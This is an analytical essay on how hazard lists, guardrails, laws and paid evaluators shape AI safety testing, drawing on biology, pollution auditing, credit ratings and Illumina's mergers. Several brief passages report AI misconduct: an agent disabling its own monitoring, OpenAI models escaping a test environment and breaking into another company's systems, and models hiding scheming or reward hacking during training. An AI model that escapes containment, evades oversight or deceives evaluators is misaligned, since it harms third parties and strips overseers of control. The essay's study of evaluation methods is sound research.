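MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium known for benchmarks of computing speed, publishes a list of hazards for testing chatbots, and this list directly affects what people measure. Before it existed, companies wrote their own. Meta made a sample list for its first Llama Guard guardrail because "there is no one standard" (*Llama Guard*, 2023).

The MLCommons list first appeared in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). It had 13 categories, including violent crime, hate, suicide and self-harm, privacy and defamation. A few of the paper's authors did most of the work over ten weeks, with comments from a working group whose weekly meetings typically drew more than 100 people. They also interviewed 12 experts from civil society and reviewed more than 25 existing lists.

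A hazard qualified for the list if it involved activity widely recognised as illegal or posed a heightened risk to society or individuals. The list covers only the content of a model's text, such as an explanation of how to build a bomb. It has no category for rogue AI agents, such as one that quietly disables its own monitoring, although the paper's introduction mentions rogue agents as a possible danger.

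The current benchmark, AILuminate, has 12 categories. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half for official grading. Each test is one message and one reply, so it cannot detect behaviour that develops over a conversation.

AILuminate's rule for medical, legal, financial and electoral advice shows how much testing for a hazard can differ from measuring an alignment property. A reply passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer, "regardless of whether the response appears to be true". This makes grading much easier because graders don't need medical knowledge. But a chatbot could pass even if it agreed with a user's mistaken belief about a drug, as long as it added a line about consulting a doctor.

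The first version also did not measure whether models refuse harmless requests. Vidgen and colleagues had prompts that could have tested this, but lacked the resources to assess the replies.

### Who wrote the list

Employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA helped write the 2024 paper, as did many academics. Several tool vendors also took part, including Credo AI, Patronus AI, Haize Labs and ActiveFence, the red-teaming company now called Alice. The AILuminate paper's lead author worked at NVIDIA. One of the project's three chairs came from Google and the other two from universities.

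Some of these vendors could benefit from a list that matches what they already sell. ActiveFence had spent years collecting abusive material, and much of the list concerns abuse. However, Vidgen and colleagues found similar categories in 17 other lists, and they also drew on the community guidelines that internet companies use to moderate posts. The emphasis on harmful content was therefore common before these vendors joined, and the authors' affiliations do not show who argued for which category.

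MLCommons also paid three suppliers to write the AILuminate prompts, after considering more than 25 candidates. The suppliers had to spread their prompts evenly across the hazards, so they could influence the wording of the tests but not the choice of categories.

### From the list to guardrails and graders

The list entered a widely available product within about three months. In July 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that Meta had trained its guardrail Llama Guard 3 on the list's 13 categories. The guardrail also had a fourteenth category, for misuse of tools that run code. Microsoft offers the guardrail in its catalogue, where Meta's entry, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes it as aligned with the MLCommons hazards. NVIDIA offers a newer version, Llama Guard 4, with categories based on the same list.

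Researchers then began using the guardrail as a grader. *DIESEL* (2024) presents a method for keeping a model's replies safe. To test it, the researchers counted a reply as unsafe if Llama Guard 3 flagged it under any of its 14 categories, and calculated

*attack success rate = unsafe replies / all requests*

A harmful reply that fits none of the categories is not counted in the numerator of this fraction, so the method looks safer than it is. In this documented case, a product's categories determined what the study measured.

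AILuminate may also depend partly on guardrails like this one. Ghosh and colleagues considered Llama Guard and three similar models as components of its grader. They keep the final choice secret so that a developer cannot use the same grader as a filter and get a perfect score.

Other guardrails use different lists of categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) explains that the categories in ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and WildGuard differ too much for a direct comparison on the AILuminate scheme, so it compares its own small guardrails with Llama Guard 3 and leaves those three out. Different lists are good for variety, but a common list is attractive because it makes guardrails easier to compare.

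Independent evaluators can also find a ready-made list useful. In summer 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested one of Google's Gemini models without letting Google see the questions. It used unpublished AILuminate prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. AVERI wanted to try out a secure way of testing, and these prompts were already available. If auditors keep choosing AILuminate for reasons like this, its categories could become what audits usually cover without anyone deciding that they should.

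No one has shown that the list has become a legal requirement, but its makers hope to influence official standards. Vidgen and colleagues name NIST and the European standards committee among their intended users, and one of AILuminate's authors worked at the European Commission's AI Office. These links show contact between the groups, but not that any official text has adopted the list.

### European standards and NIST guidance

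The European committee JTC 21 drafts technical standards to support the EU's AI Act. National standards bodies send experts to it, and the experts usually need an employer who will pay for their time, which favours companies over small charities. But membership alone is weak evidence of influence. Researchers would need the successive drafts and comments to find out who added or removed a property.

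The Act limits what the committee can choose. Its requirements for high-risk systems include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. A standard for human oversight could include a test of whether a system accepts correction, but it could also require only a stop button and a trained operator.

NIST's guidance is voluntary, and the agency develops it with public comments and working groups that companies can join. Its 2023 framework for managing AI risk describes trustworthy AI as reliable, safe, secure, transparent and fair, among other qualities. A more specific 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks. One is confidently stated falsehoods, and another, on how people relate to AI, covers over-reliance and emotional entanglement. Sycophancy has no category of its own, so an evaluator could measure it under these headings but would have to think of it first.

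### What the laws of 2026 cover

Several American states passed laws on outside evaluation in 2026. Some concern independent verification organisations, which a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems against stated criteria. The table compares three state laws, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Law or code | Who has to take part | What evaluators examine |
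|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of advanced models, every year from 2028 | Compliance with rules on catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 | No developer; evaluators can apply for state designation | Safety and risk, mainly of models |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No company; the state can approve up to five evaluators | Risks and harms that the state specifies, in AI systems |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign the code | Systemic risks from general-purpose models |

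The Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that these developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Because the yearly audit checks compliance, an auditor could confirm that a developer followed the rules without running any new tests of its model. The developer's own framework may strongly influence which properties anyone measures within the category of catastrophic risk.

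California's law leaves more freedom in choosing which properties to measure. It requires evaluators to show expertise, independence and documented methods, but does not require companies to hire them. Evaluators may therefore offer to measure whatever companies will pay for.

Connecticut lets the state choose which risks are assessed, and officials could specify deception or sycophancy. Companies have a reason to volunteer for verification because passing can help them in a civil lawsuit. A bill introduced in Ohio would instead license evaluators for whichever risks they decided to assess.

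The EU code comes closest to naming alignment properties. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It also lists tendencies that could contribute to such risks, including deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators carry out model evaluations. A developer that signs the code has a reason to pay for tests that most of Promptfoo's customers would never need.

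### Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

Kalkar and colleagues think most of these schemes focus on the wrong things. Current and proposed American laws mostly deal with catastrophic risks from a few developers' models, but many more organisations use AI than build it. In one survey, 91% of North American respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one part of the business. These organisations need to know how a system will perform in their own setting, which a test of the underlying model may not show. For example, the same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent evaluation.

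They also object to the developers' role in defining the risks. A draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model. The risk would have to involve at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot's flattery led two million people to lose $400 each on bad investments, the $800 million total would fall below the threshold, and even a larger loss would not count because flattery is not one of the three causes.

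All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two work for the company Humane Intelligence. Broader evaluation requirements could benefit these organisations, but readers can check the differences between the laws without relying on the authors' opinions.

There is a strong case for starting with catastrophic risks. A very unlikely disaster can matter as much as a common harm. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, its expected cost is

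$10 trillion × 0.0001 = $1 billion a year,

which is more than the investors in the example lost. Nobody knows the true probability, and the comparison depends heavily on it. But society can often correct an everyday harm after noticing it, whereas it may not recover from a catastrophe. Customers and existing regulators can also see many everyday harms for themselves. They cannot see how a developer uses an unreleased model.

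*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes a version of this argument about the risks of AI that developers use internally. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped the company's restricted test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Customers' tests of released products could not have prevented this. The paper recommends that outside evaluators examine how developers monitor and restrict their internal agents, and whether models show deception or reward hacking at any stage of development.

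A focus on catastrophe can therefore lead to more measurement of some alignment properties, especially deception and evasion of oversight. Sycophancy is more likely to be neglected, because its harms are usually small and spread over many people. Kalkar and colleagues want broader evaluations that cover reliability, security, accessibility, effects on work, sustainability and accountability. Sycophancy would fit under the consequences of routine use, but someone would still have to add it to the evaluations.

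### Who makes these choices

Legislators make the final decision about what a law covers, and the contrast between Illinois and Connecticut shows that they have alternatives. Developers and safety researchers appear to have influenced these choices more than tool vendors have. Anthropic drafted a bill, and AVERI, whose director used to lead policy research at OpenAI, endorsed the one that became law in Illinois. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found evaluators and developers' staff often share social networks and ideas about AI risk. This can make it hard to tell which group an idea came from.

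There is no comparable evidence that vendors of testing software shaped the 2026 laws. Vendors may have more influence when the laws take effect. Many of the American bills state that standards for assessing AI are lacking and refer to existing guidance instead. An auditor with a deadline will need tests that already exist, run reliably and produce a report. A vendor with such tests could end up supplying the details that legislators left out. This is conjecture, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

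The MLCommons list supports a similar conclusion about developers. Vendors helped write the list, but it spread because Meta, whose employees had also contributed, built it into a free guardrail that other companies then distributed.

### Requiring tests that nobody would buy

Standards can also include tests that the market neglects. A shop has little reason to pay for a test of whether its chatbot will explain how to make nerve gas. But AILuminate has 1,000 official prompts in each hazard category, including indiscriminate weapons, regardless of demand, so a company that wants an overall grade has to be tested in every category.

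Some measurements may be made only if they are required. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine models during training, because a tendency to scheme might appear partway through and be hidden by the end. It doubts that developers will buy this as a service. MINT Research reports that Apollo thinks outsiders are most needed for the failures that developers have the least reason to investigate.

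A law that requires a test score does not create a valid test. If Illinois required a score for honesty, auditors might choose whichever test was easiest to run, and developers would train their models to pass it. The required score would then largely fail to measure honesty.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest introducing requirements in stages. Evaluators would start with criteria they can already measure reliably, and other criteria would become compulsory as methods improved. On its own, this would favour properties that already have good tools, so evaluators would also have to disclose when they were asked about a property that no existing method can reliably measure. Funders could use those disclosures to decide which tests to develop next, including tests that no vendor expects to sell.

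## Shared test materials, open tools and user-designed instruments

A law can require a test for a neglected property, but someone still has to make a test that works. Biologists have tried several ways to improve the commercial tools they use. Some of these made existing measurements more trustworthy, while others changed what researchers could measure.

### One set of samples for seven kinds of microarray

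In the early 2000s, many biologists doubted DNA microarrays because different brands could give different results for which genes were active. *Review of the literature examining the correlation among DNA microarray technologies* (Yauk and Berndt, 2007) lists 13 comparisons from before 2004, five of which concluded that the technologies disagreed. Critical papers like these led to the MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC) project, according to *In Search of Microarray Standards* in The Scientist. MAQC was the first project of the consortium that the FDA began leading in 2005. More than 130 scientists from 51 organisations compared six commercial types of microarray with one that an institution had developed in-house (*Proceedings of the First International Conference on Toxicogenomics Integrated with Environmental Sciences*).

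The project used two samples (A and B) of RNA, the molecule that cells make when a gene is active, and two mixtures of them (Chen, Hsueh and colleagues, 2007, *Reproducibility of microarray data*). Sample C was 75% A and 25% B, and sample D was the reverse. Each type of microarray generally went to three laboratories, which measured every sample five times.

Nobody knew the true activity of each gene in A or B, but the mixtures still allowed a check. If a gene's level is *a* in the first sample and *b* in the second, then the mixtures should give

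*c = 0.75a + 0.25b* and *d = 0.25a + 0.75b*

A gene measured at 100 in A and 20 in B should therefore measure 80 in C and 40 in D. If it measures 60 in C, something is wrong with the measurements, even if nobody can say whether 100 was the right value for A.

The project's own papers reported strong agreement between the different types. Chen, who worked at the FDA, and his colleagues were less satisfied after reanalysing about 12,000 genes on five of the commercial types. The readings for C and D were close to the predictions, with correlations above 0.9 on every type, and the change from A to B had a median correlation of 0.85 between types. But these high correlations had hidden inconsistent patterns across the five types in 30% of the genes.

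The shared samples made it possible to find these inconsistencies, but they could not show which genes the microarrays left out. The reanalysis covered only genes that all five types could measure. MAQC therefore helped with accuracy but did little to widen the range of genes measured.

The same is true of the external RNA controls that Affymetrix and the US standards agency NIST coordinated. BioTechniques' *Microarray Standards*, which dates from before 2005 although the journal posted it online in 2018, describes the plan. The group wanted about 100 RNA sequences, most of them unlike anything in the human or mouse genome. A laboratory would add known amounts to its sample and check whether the readings rose and fell as expected. The sample itself could not produce a signal for these controls, so they would be a clean test of the experiment. For the same reason, they could not show that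 a microarray lacked a probe for some human gene.

One participant, Ernest Kawasaki of the National Cancer Institute, thought the technical work would be easier than getting the companies to sell the controls without competing over them.

### Testing antibodies with their makers' help

Biologists use antibodies, which are proteins that stick to other proteins, to find where a protein is and how much of it there is. Companies sell more than six million antibodies. About half fail to meet basic standards, according to an estimate in Kahn, Virk and colleagues (2024), *Antibody characterization is critical to enhance reproducibility in biomedical research*.

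Antibody makers have little financial reason to test each product thoroughly. Ayoubi, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling of an antibody validation procedure enables quantification of antibody performance*, report that most antibodies bring in less than $5,000 in total sales, while testing the antibodies for a single protein costs about $25,000. Their open-science programme, YCharOS, lowers the cost per antibody by testing products from several companies together. It received an average of 9.5 antibodies for each protein, so testing cost roughly $2,600 per antibody, excluding the antibodies themselves and the special cells needed for the test.

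Those cells come in pairs, an ordinary human cell line and the same line with the gene for the target protein disabled by gene editing. A good antibody gives a signal in the ordinary cells and none in the edited ones. If the edited cells also give a signal, the antibody is binding to something else.

Ten companies, with about 27% of world production, supplied 614 antibodies for 65 proteins. They chose which products to send, agreed to the protocols and reviewed each report before publication. More than half of the antibodies failed in at least one of three common uses, and for 409 of them the results conflicted with the maker's recommendations. The companies withdrew 73 of those 409 from sale and changed the recommended uses of another 153. Together these make up 55% of the antibodies with conflicting results, which is a lot for a programme with no legal powers. The other 183 were still on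 sale with the same recommendations when the paper came out.

Cooperation can also be good for business. Abcam, one of the makers, advertises that its antibodies did better than its competitors' in YCharOS tests, although that is the company's own reading of the data.

Most of this improved accuracy, but a tool that measures the wrong thing is a problem of both accuracy and scope. Ayoubi and colleagues found 2,010 papers that had used some of the tested antibodies for western blots, a method that separates proteins by size. Of those papers, 31% used an antibody that had failed the test. Researchers who used one may think they have measured a protein when they have not.

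The tests also revealed new uses for existing products. The companies had not recommended 471 of the antibodies for pulling a protein out of a mixture, perhaps because nobody had tried it, but 37% of those 471 could do it.

YCharOS's partners now supply about 80% of renewable antibodies, which makers can reproduce consistently, but YCharOS still lacks some popular products of an older kind, according to *A guide to selecting high-performing antibodies for ASM*. It also does not repeat its experiments. The wider problem persists. In March 2026, Only Good Antibodies' *Latest Updates & Research* (2026) announced a review of 785 publications and 15 recommendations from a panel of 32 experts.

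### Models with planted faults

The closest equivalent in AI to an edited cell line is a model with a planted fault. For example, researchers train a copy of a model to flatter users, then check whether a testing tool can distinguish the copy from the original. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers who did not know the objective to find it. However, competing vendors do not seem to have an agreed set of such models on which to test their products.

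A set like this could copy MAQC's mixtures. Researchers could train four copies of a model, each on more flattering text than the last, and check whether each vendor's tool ranked them in the right order. They could not expect the scores to be proportional to the amount of flattering text, because a model trained on three times as much might not flatter three times as often.

Planted faults would be less dependable than edited cells, since training a model to flatter may also make it more cheerful or more talkative. A tool could then identify the faulty copy by its tone and still miss flattery in an ordinary model. Planted faults may also be easier to find than faults that arose by accident. The set would include only the faults its makers thought of, so its scope would be limited, like MAQC's.

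Training on the reference tests is a more serious problem. The consortium published its microarray data, and commercial vendors sell some of the samples (Xu and colleagues). Making these available was fairly safe, but AI developers could train their models on any public reference tests, and a tool vendor could adjust its detector until it recognised every published faulty model.

Keeping some of the models secret would help, but a small secret set gives weak evidence. Suppose a tool finds the fault in all ten secret models. A tool that detects only 74% of such faults would still manage this about one time in twenty, because

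0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

The organisers would need many more models to show that a tool is reliable, and they would have to replace them whenever details leaked.

### Rules for reporting results

Microarray researchers also agreed on what a published paper should disclose. In May 2000, a working group of MGED, the society that drafted standards for microarray data, proposed the minimum information that readers need to interpret and repeat an experiment. The proposal became MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment).

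*The Second International Meeting on Microarray Data Standards, Annotations, Ontologies and Databases* (Hayes, 2000) describes a talk in which the speaker adjusted data on yeast cells at two stages of growth, using three common methods. Each method gave a completely different picture of which genes had become more or less active. The working group on such adjustments decided against imposing one method. It wanted researchers to submit their raw data and "let the user decide".

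According to Yauk and Berndt, by 2007 a large majority of journals required authors to follow MIAME and put their data in a public repository. They illustrate the value of public data with a widely cited comparison of three types of microarray, which had found correlations of only 0.48 to 0.59 between them. Other researchers reanalysed the data and concluded that the original experiments were inconsistent and the statistics unsuitable, so the poor agreement was weak evidence about the microarrays themselves. But the reporting rules for authors did not bind manufacturers. When Yauk's team compared six technologies, it could not match their probes by DNA sequence because some suppliers had not released the sequences.

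MIAME could help with neglected genes, even though it did not add any genes to a microarray. Raw data include readings for genes that the authors never discuss, and other researchers can study them later.

AI now has similar projects. Every Eval Ever, which launched in February 2026, is a common format for test results and a public collection of them. It can convert results from several evaluation frameworks, including Inspect. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines this collection with information about the tests and the models, and flags whatever is missing. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

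Published benchmark results are often impossible to check. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers gave none. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for.

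In the collection, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. This resembles the state of microarrays before MAQC, although some of the disagreement may come from differences in how people ran the tests. The collection contains too many English-language tests and leading models to represent AI evaluation as a whole.

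A common format can reveal some gaps in testing. Reuel, Chim and colleagues sort benchmarks into 18 categories, so a reader can see which kinds of test attract few results or depend on developers' own reports. Results that came only from developers were rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%) and more common for benchmarks of AI agents (15.1%). But a property without a benchmark has no entry, so readers cannot see from the format that it is missing.

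Enforcement is weaker than for MIAME, because biologists had to comply if they wanted to publish in a leading journal, whereas AI developers can put results on their own websites in whatever form they like. *Evaluation Cards* sets no pass mark and awards no grades. It collects most of its information automatically, partly because evaluators have been slow to fill in earlier forms.

### Chips that researchers helped to design

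Genetics has stronger evidence that users can change what a commercial product measures. PAGE, a consortium that the US National Human Genome Research Institute started in 2008, studies genes and disease in diverse populations. Starting in 2013, it worked with Illumina and a consortium studying asthma in people of African ancestry to design the Multi-Ethnic Genotyping Array, or MEGA.

*Strategies for Enriching Variant Coverage in Candidate Disease Loci* (Bien, Wojcik and colleagues, 2016) describes the chip's contents. About 250,000 SNPs came from an existing Illumina product that suited European and East Asian ancestry, so that researchers could compare new results with old ones. Another 700,000 improved coverage of African ancestry, 300,000 captured less common variation in several populations, and 400,000 came mainly from studies of protein-coding DNA in diverse groups.

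PAGE also asked for variants related to the diseases it was studying. Illumina's design filter removed those the chip would probably read badly, and the losses were very uneven.

| What PAGE asked for | Requested | On the chip | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tag SNPs near genes of interest | 28,465 | 25,388 | 89% |
| Variants for narrowing down known links to disease | 15,049 | 11,974 | 80% |
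| Priorities of the teams studying each disease | 3,752 | 2,278 | 61% |
| Variants that affect gene activity in laboratory tests | 2,617 | 1,577 | 60% |
| Extra variants in protein-coding DNA | 14,001 | 5,733 | 41% |

PAGE could therefore choose what to request, but Illumina's technology still ruled out much of it. Users who design their own alignment tests may face the same limit with properties that are hard to grade.

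Independent researchers later checked how well MEGA covered African genomes. *The Extent and Impact of Variation in ADME Genes* examined genes that control how the body absorbs, processes and removes drugs. It identified 93 common high-impact variants in complete genome sequences from African populations. MEGA, with 1.43 million SNPs, included 50 of them, while Illumina's Omni chip, with 2.39 million, included 19. This is good evidence that the collaboration widened what a standard instrument could measure, and PAGE used MEGA on 51,650 people. However, both chips directly measured fewer than 5% of all the variants in the most important of these genes, and Omni measured more of them than MEGA.

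MEGA was also limited by the source of its 700,000 SNPs for African ancestry, the African Power Chip. According to the research consortium Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa, 2015), that chip drew mainly on African-Americans, Afro-Caribbeans and other people of African descent outside Africa. H3Africa wanted a chip based on people living across the continent.

The consortium chose 350 samples to sequence, prioritizing ethnic and language groups missing from existing data. According to H3Africa's *Frequently asked questions*, about three-quarters of the final chip came from existing products and the consortium selected the rest. In H3Africa's own computer tests, the chip covered African variation better than others of similar size.

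### Why Illumina cooperated

Both groups had money and many samples. The NIH funded PAGE, and the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, initially committed $37 million to H3Africa. A company that wanted orders from these researchers had good reason to make what they asked for. Public money had given researchers similar influence over the earlier chips (Rajagopalan and Fujimura).

Illumina also had a serious competitor, Affymetrix, which offered its own custom design service. A research programme at the American health company Kaiser Permanente used that service to make separate chips for people of European, East Asian, African-American and Latino ancestry. H3Africa considered price, speed and the vendor's willingness to include everything it asked for before it chose Illumina. It then negotiated low prices for African scientists, and Illumina provided a free scanner and paid to ship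 samples.

Knowledge was as important as money. H3Africa's researchers could sequence whole genomes, so they knew which variants the standard chips missed and could give Illumina a precise list. They told Illumina which probes to make but not why they wanted them, and Illumina owns no rights to the chosen content.

Users have continued to customise Illumina's chips, though usually only a small part of each. *NeuroBooster Array*, for example, describes a chip for neurological disorders with more than 1.9 million standard variants and 95,273 custom ones, which make up less than 5% of its content.

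Open evaluation frameworks are the closest AI equivalent. Specialists such as the UK AI Security Institute already add their own tests to them without placing a large order or getting a vendor's agreement.

But cheap customisation removes one reason to cooperate. A chip has limited space and costs a lot to design, so the researchers in PAGE had to pool their requests and agree on priorities. Everyone who bought the chip then measured the same additional variants. Someone who writes a private alignment test doesn't need to consult anyone, and other users may never see the test. Hospitals or consumer organisations could get closer to PAGE's result by agreeing on a list of properties to measure and adding their tests to a public collection.

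PAGE also had two advantages that are harder to copy. It already held the DNA it wanted to study, and genome sequencing gave it a nearly complete list of what a chip could measure.

### Making tools for neglected subjects

Sometimes no existing product can be adapted, and somebody has to pay for a new tool. Kahn and colleagues explain that antibody companies concentrated on the most widely used antibodies because these were the most profitable. For a large share of human proteins, either no good antibody exists or researchers cannot tell which of the untested ones are good.

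Large projects have tried to fill the gap. The Human Protein Atlas, which began in the early 2000s, set out to map every human protein and relied heavily on antibodies. The Protein Capture Reagents Program and Affinomics each had five years of funding. In 2024, Kahn and colleagues still described a serious shortage of well-tested antibodies. The shortage might have been worse without these projects, but making more antibodies was clearly not enough.

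YCharOS started from the proteins that funders wanted to study, whether or not good antibodies were available. An NIH-funded project on little-studied genes nominated 32 proteins related to Alzheimer's disease. Another 22 came from a project on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement. Five more came from a Parkinson's charity and six from industry. Fifty of the 65 proteins were fairly obscure, with fewer than 500 publications each.

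Good tools already existed for many of them. YCharOS found at least one renewable antibody that worked in western blots for 50 of the 65 proteins. It also tested renewable antibodies for showing where a protein sits inside a cell, and found one that worked for 30 of 56 proteins. Ayoubi and colleagues therefore recommend searching the existing catalogues first and spending money on new antibodies only where the search fails. They estimate that testing antibodies for every human protein would cost about $50 million, again excluding the cost of the antibodies and edited cells. They do not show that biologists then studied the neglected proteins more. The history of nuclear receptors suggests that some would, since research on a receptor tended to grow once a good probe was on sale.

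A funder could take the same approach to alignment. It might ask people who use chatbots for relationship advice what they need to know, search the public collections for tests of flattery in that setting, and check those tests on models that do and don't flatter users. It would commission a new test only if none worked. This would reuse existing work and leave a record of which properties had no adequate test.

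Most existing commissioned tests serve purposes other than measuring alignment. MLCommons paid suppliers to write prompts for every hazard on its list, and OpenAI paid for hundreds of difficult mathematics problems. These examples show that a buyer can commission a large new test. But unlike a renewable antibody, an alignment test would need replacing once developers had trained on it, so a grant that pays only for the first version could leave the property unmeasured again.

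## Independent payment, competition law and public evaluators

A good test can still produce misleading results if the evaluator wants to please the company being tested. AI developers usually choose their outside evaluators and often pay them, much as factories have chosen their pollution auditors and banks have chosen their rating agencies. Researchers have studied the effects of changing those older arrangements.

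### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where many plants must have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

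Under the new system, each plant got a randomly chosen auditor, so it could not look for a lenient one. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not punish an honest report by refusing to pay. Technical staff also repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Repeat checks can deter cheating even if they cover only a few readings. If staff repeat one reading in five, chosen at random, and an auditor has falsified ten, the chance that they repeat at least one of the false ones is

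1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch between an auditor's reading and the repeat proves little. That variation is much less likely to explain why an auditor's readings are nearly always lower than the repeats.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the old payment arrangement caused the false reports, rather than a shortage of honest auditors.

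Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator could close them. Measurement alone might have achieved much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), a related experiment by the same researchers, found that roughly doubling the number of government inspections did little to reduce average pollution.

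AI regulators could copy all the main parts of the new system. Repeat checks might even be easier for AI than for smoke emissions, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second evaluator to test, while past emissions can't be measured again. Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder, because it requires several capable evaluators and few organisations can currently assess an advanced model from the inside.

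The trial cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat checks produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all three. Random assignment may have been essential, or repeat checks might have been enough on their own. To separate their effects, researchers would need eight groups, one for each combination of the three. There are far too few leading AI developers for that, but a trial could use the thousands of companies that run chatbots built on other companies' models.

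The Gujarat auditors also had no say in which pollutants they measured. The new system made them more honest about the substances on the regulator's list, but it gave nobody a reason to look for others. The results are therefore excellent evidence about the accuracy of audits but almost no evidence about their scope. An AI evaluator with perfect financial independence could likewise report truthfully on a list of hazards that omits sycophancy.

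### Credit-rating agencies after 2008

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Kalkar and colleagues use the agencies as a warning for AI. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating for a package of loans could go to another agency, and investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk.

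A change in the 1970s gives better evidence about how payment affects ratings than the crisis does. For a few years, Moody's charged issuers for rating their bonds while its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until 1974, when it also began charging issuers. Its ratings then rose and the difference disappeared.

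American reforms after 2008 left issuers paying for ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office to examine the rating agencies every year, made them easier to sue, and required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules. The Senate had voted to have a board assign agencies to certain securities, which would have been closer to the Gujarat system. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission did not adopt it.

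The Dodd-Frank reforms do not seem to have made corporate bond ratings more accurate. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after the law, agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades were less informative to investors. The agencies may have been protecting themselves from lawsuits and criticism. An AI evaluator might do the same if it faced heavy penalties for missing a problem and none for a false alarm.

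The Dodd-Frank Act requires a credit rating agency to publish a form with each rating that names the kinds of risk the rating leaves out, such as the risk that an investor will be unable to sell. A similar form for AI could list the alignment properties that an evaluator did not test, though only those the evaluator knows about. It would cost very little, and a customer who had never thought of sycophancy would at least see it listed.

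### Illumina and the market for sequencing machines

Competition law can also protect measurement by keeping toolmakers separate. Illumina, which makes genotyping chips, is also the leading maker of machines that read DNA. These machines mostly read short fragments of a few hundred letters, which software then pieces together. This works poorly for repetitive DNA because, if a sequence of 1,000 letters occurs in several places, a 300-letter fragment from its middle fits all of them equally well.

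Pacific Biosciences makes machines that read more than 10,000 DNA letters at a time, so a single fragment can cover the repeat and the distinctive DNA on both sides of it. In November 2018, Illumina agreed to buy the company for about $1.2 billion. British regulators provisionally found that the deal would harm competition, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop it, arguing that Illumina was trying to protect a monopoly. The companies dropped the deal in January 2020.

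After the deal collapsed, Pacific Biosciences remained independent and kept selling an instrument that could measure what machines from Illumina, the market leader, often missed. In 2022, scientists relied heavily on long fragments read by Pacific Biosciences machines to publish the first complete sequence of a human genome, including about 8% that earlier versions had lacked. But the company had developed the accurate version of its method before the deal collapsed, and a British firm, Oxford Nanopore, also sold machines that read long fragments. If the merger had gone through, Illumina might have kept the product and sold it more widely. The case shows how a merger could threaten variety in measurement, but it does not show that blocking this one preserved that variety.

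The Grail case was about access to a supplier's machines. Grail, which Illumina had founded and then spun off, sells a blood test that screens for many types of cancer. Companies developing rival tests needed Illumina's machines. When Illumina bought back Grail in 2021, regulators feared that Illumina would charge those companies more or give them worse service. Illumina offered its customers long-term contracts on equal terms, but the FTC and the European Commission both ordered it to sell Grail.

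Illumina spun Grail off again in June 2024, although neither order fully survived in court. An American appeals court had agreed with much of the FTC's case but sent it back because the agency had applied the wrong standard to the contracts. The EU's highest court later ruled that the Commission had no authority to review the deal. The companies had separated by then, so there is no way to know what Illumina would have done to the rival tests if it had kept Grail.

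The reasoning in the Grail case could apply to a developer that buys an evaluation company. American merger guidelines from 2023 cover deals that let a company limit its rivals' access to something they need to compete. A case over Promptfoo would be weak, because its open licence allows anyone to copy the code if OpenAI neglects users of other developers' models. OpenAI also explored buying Goodfire, and that purchase would raise a harder question because rivals could not copy Goodfire's team of specialists.

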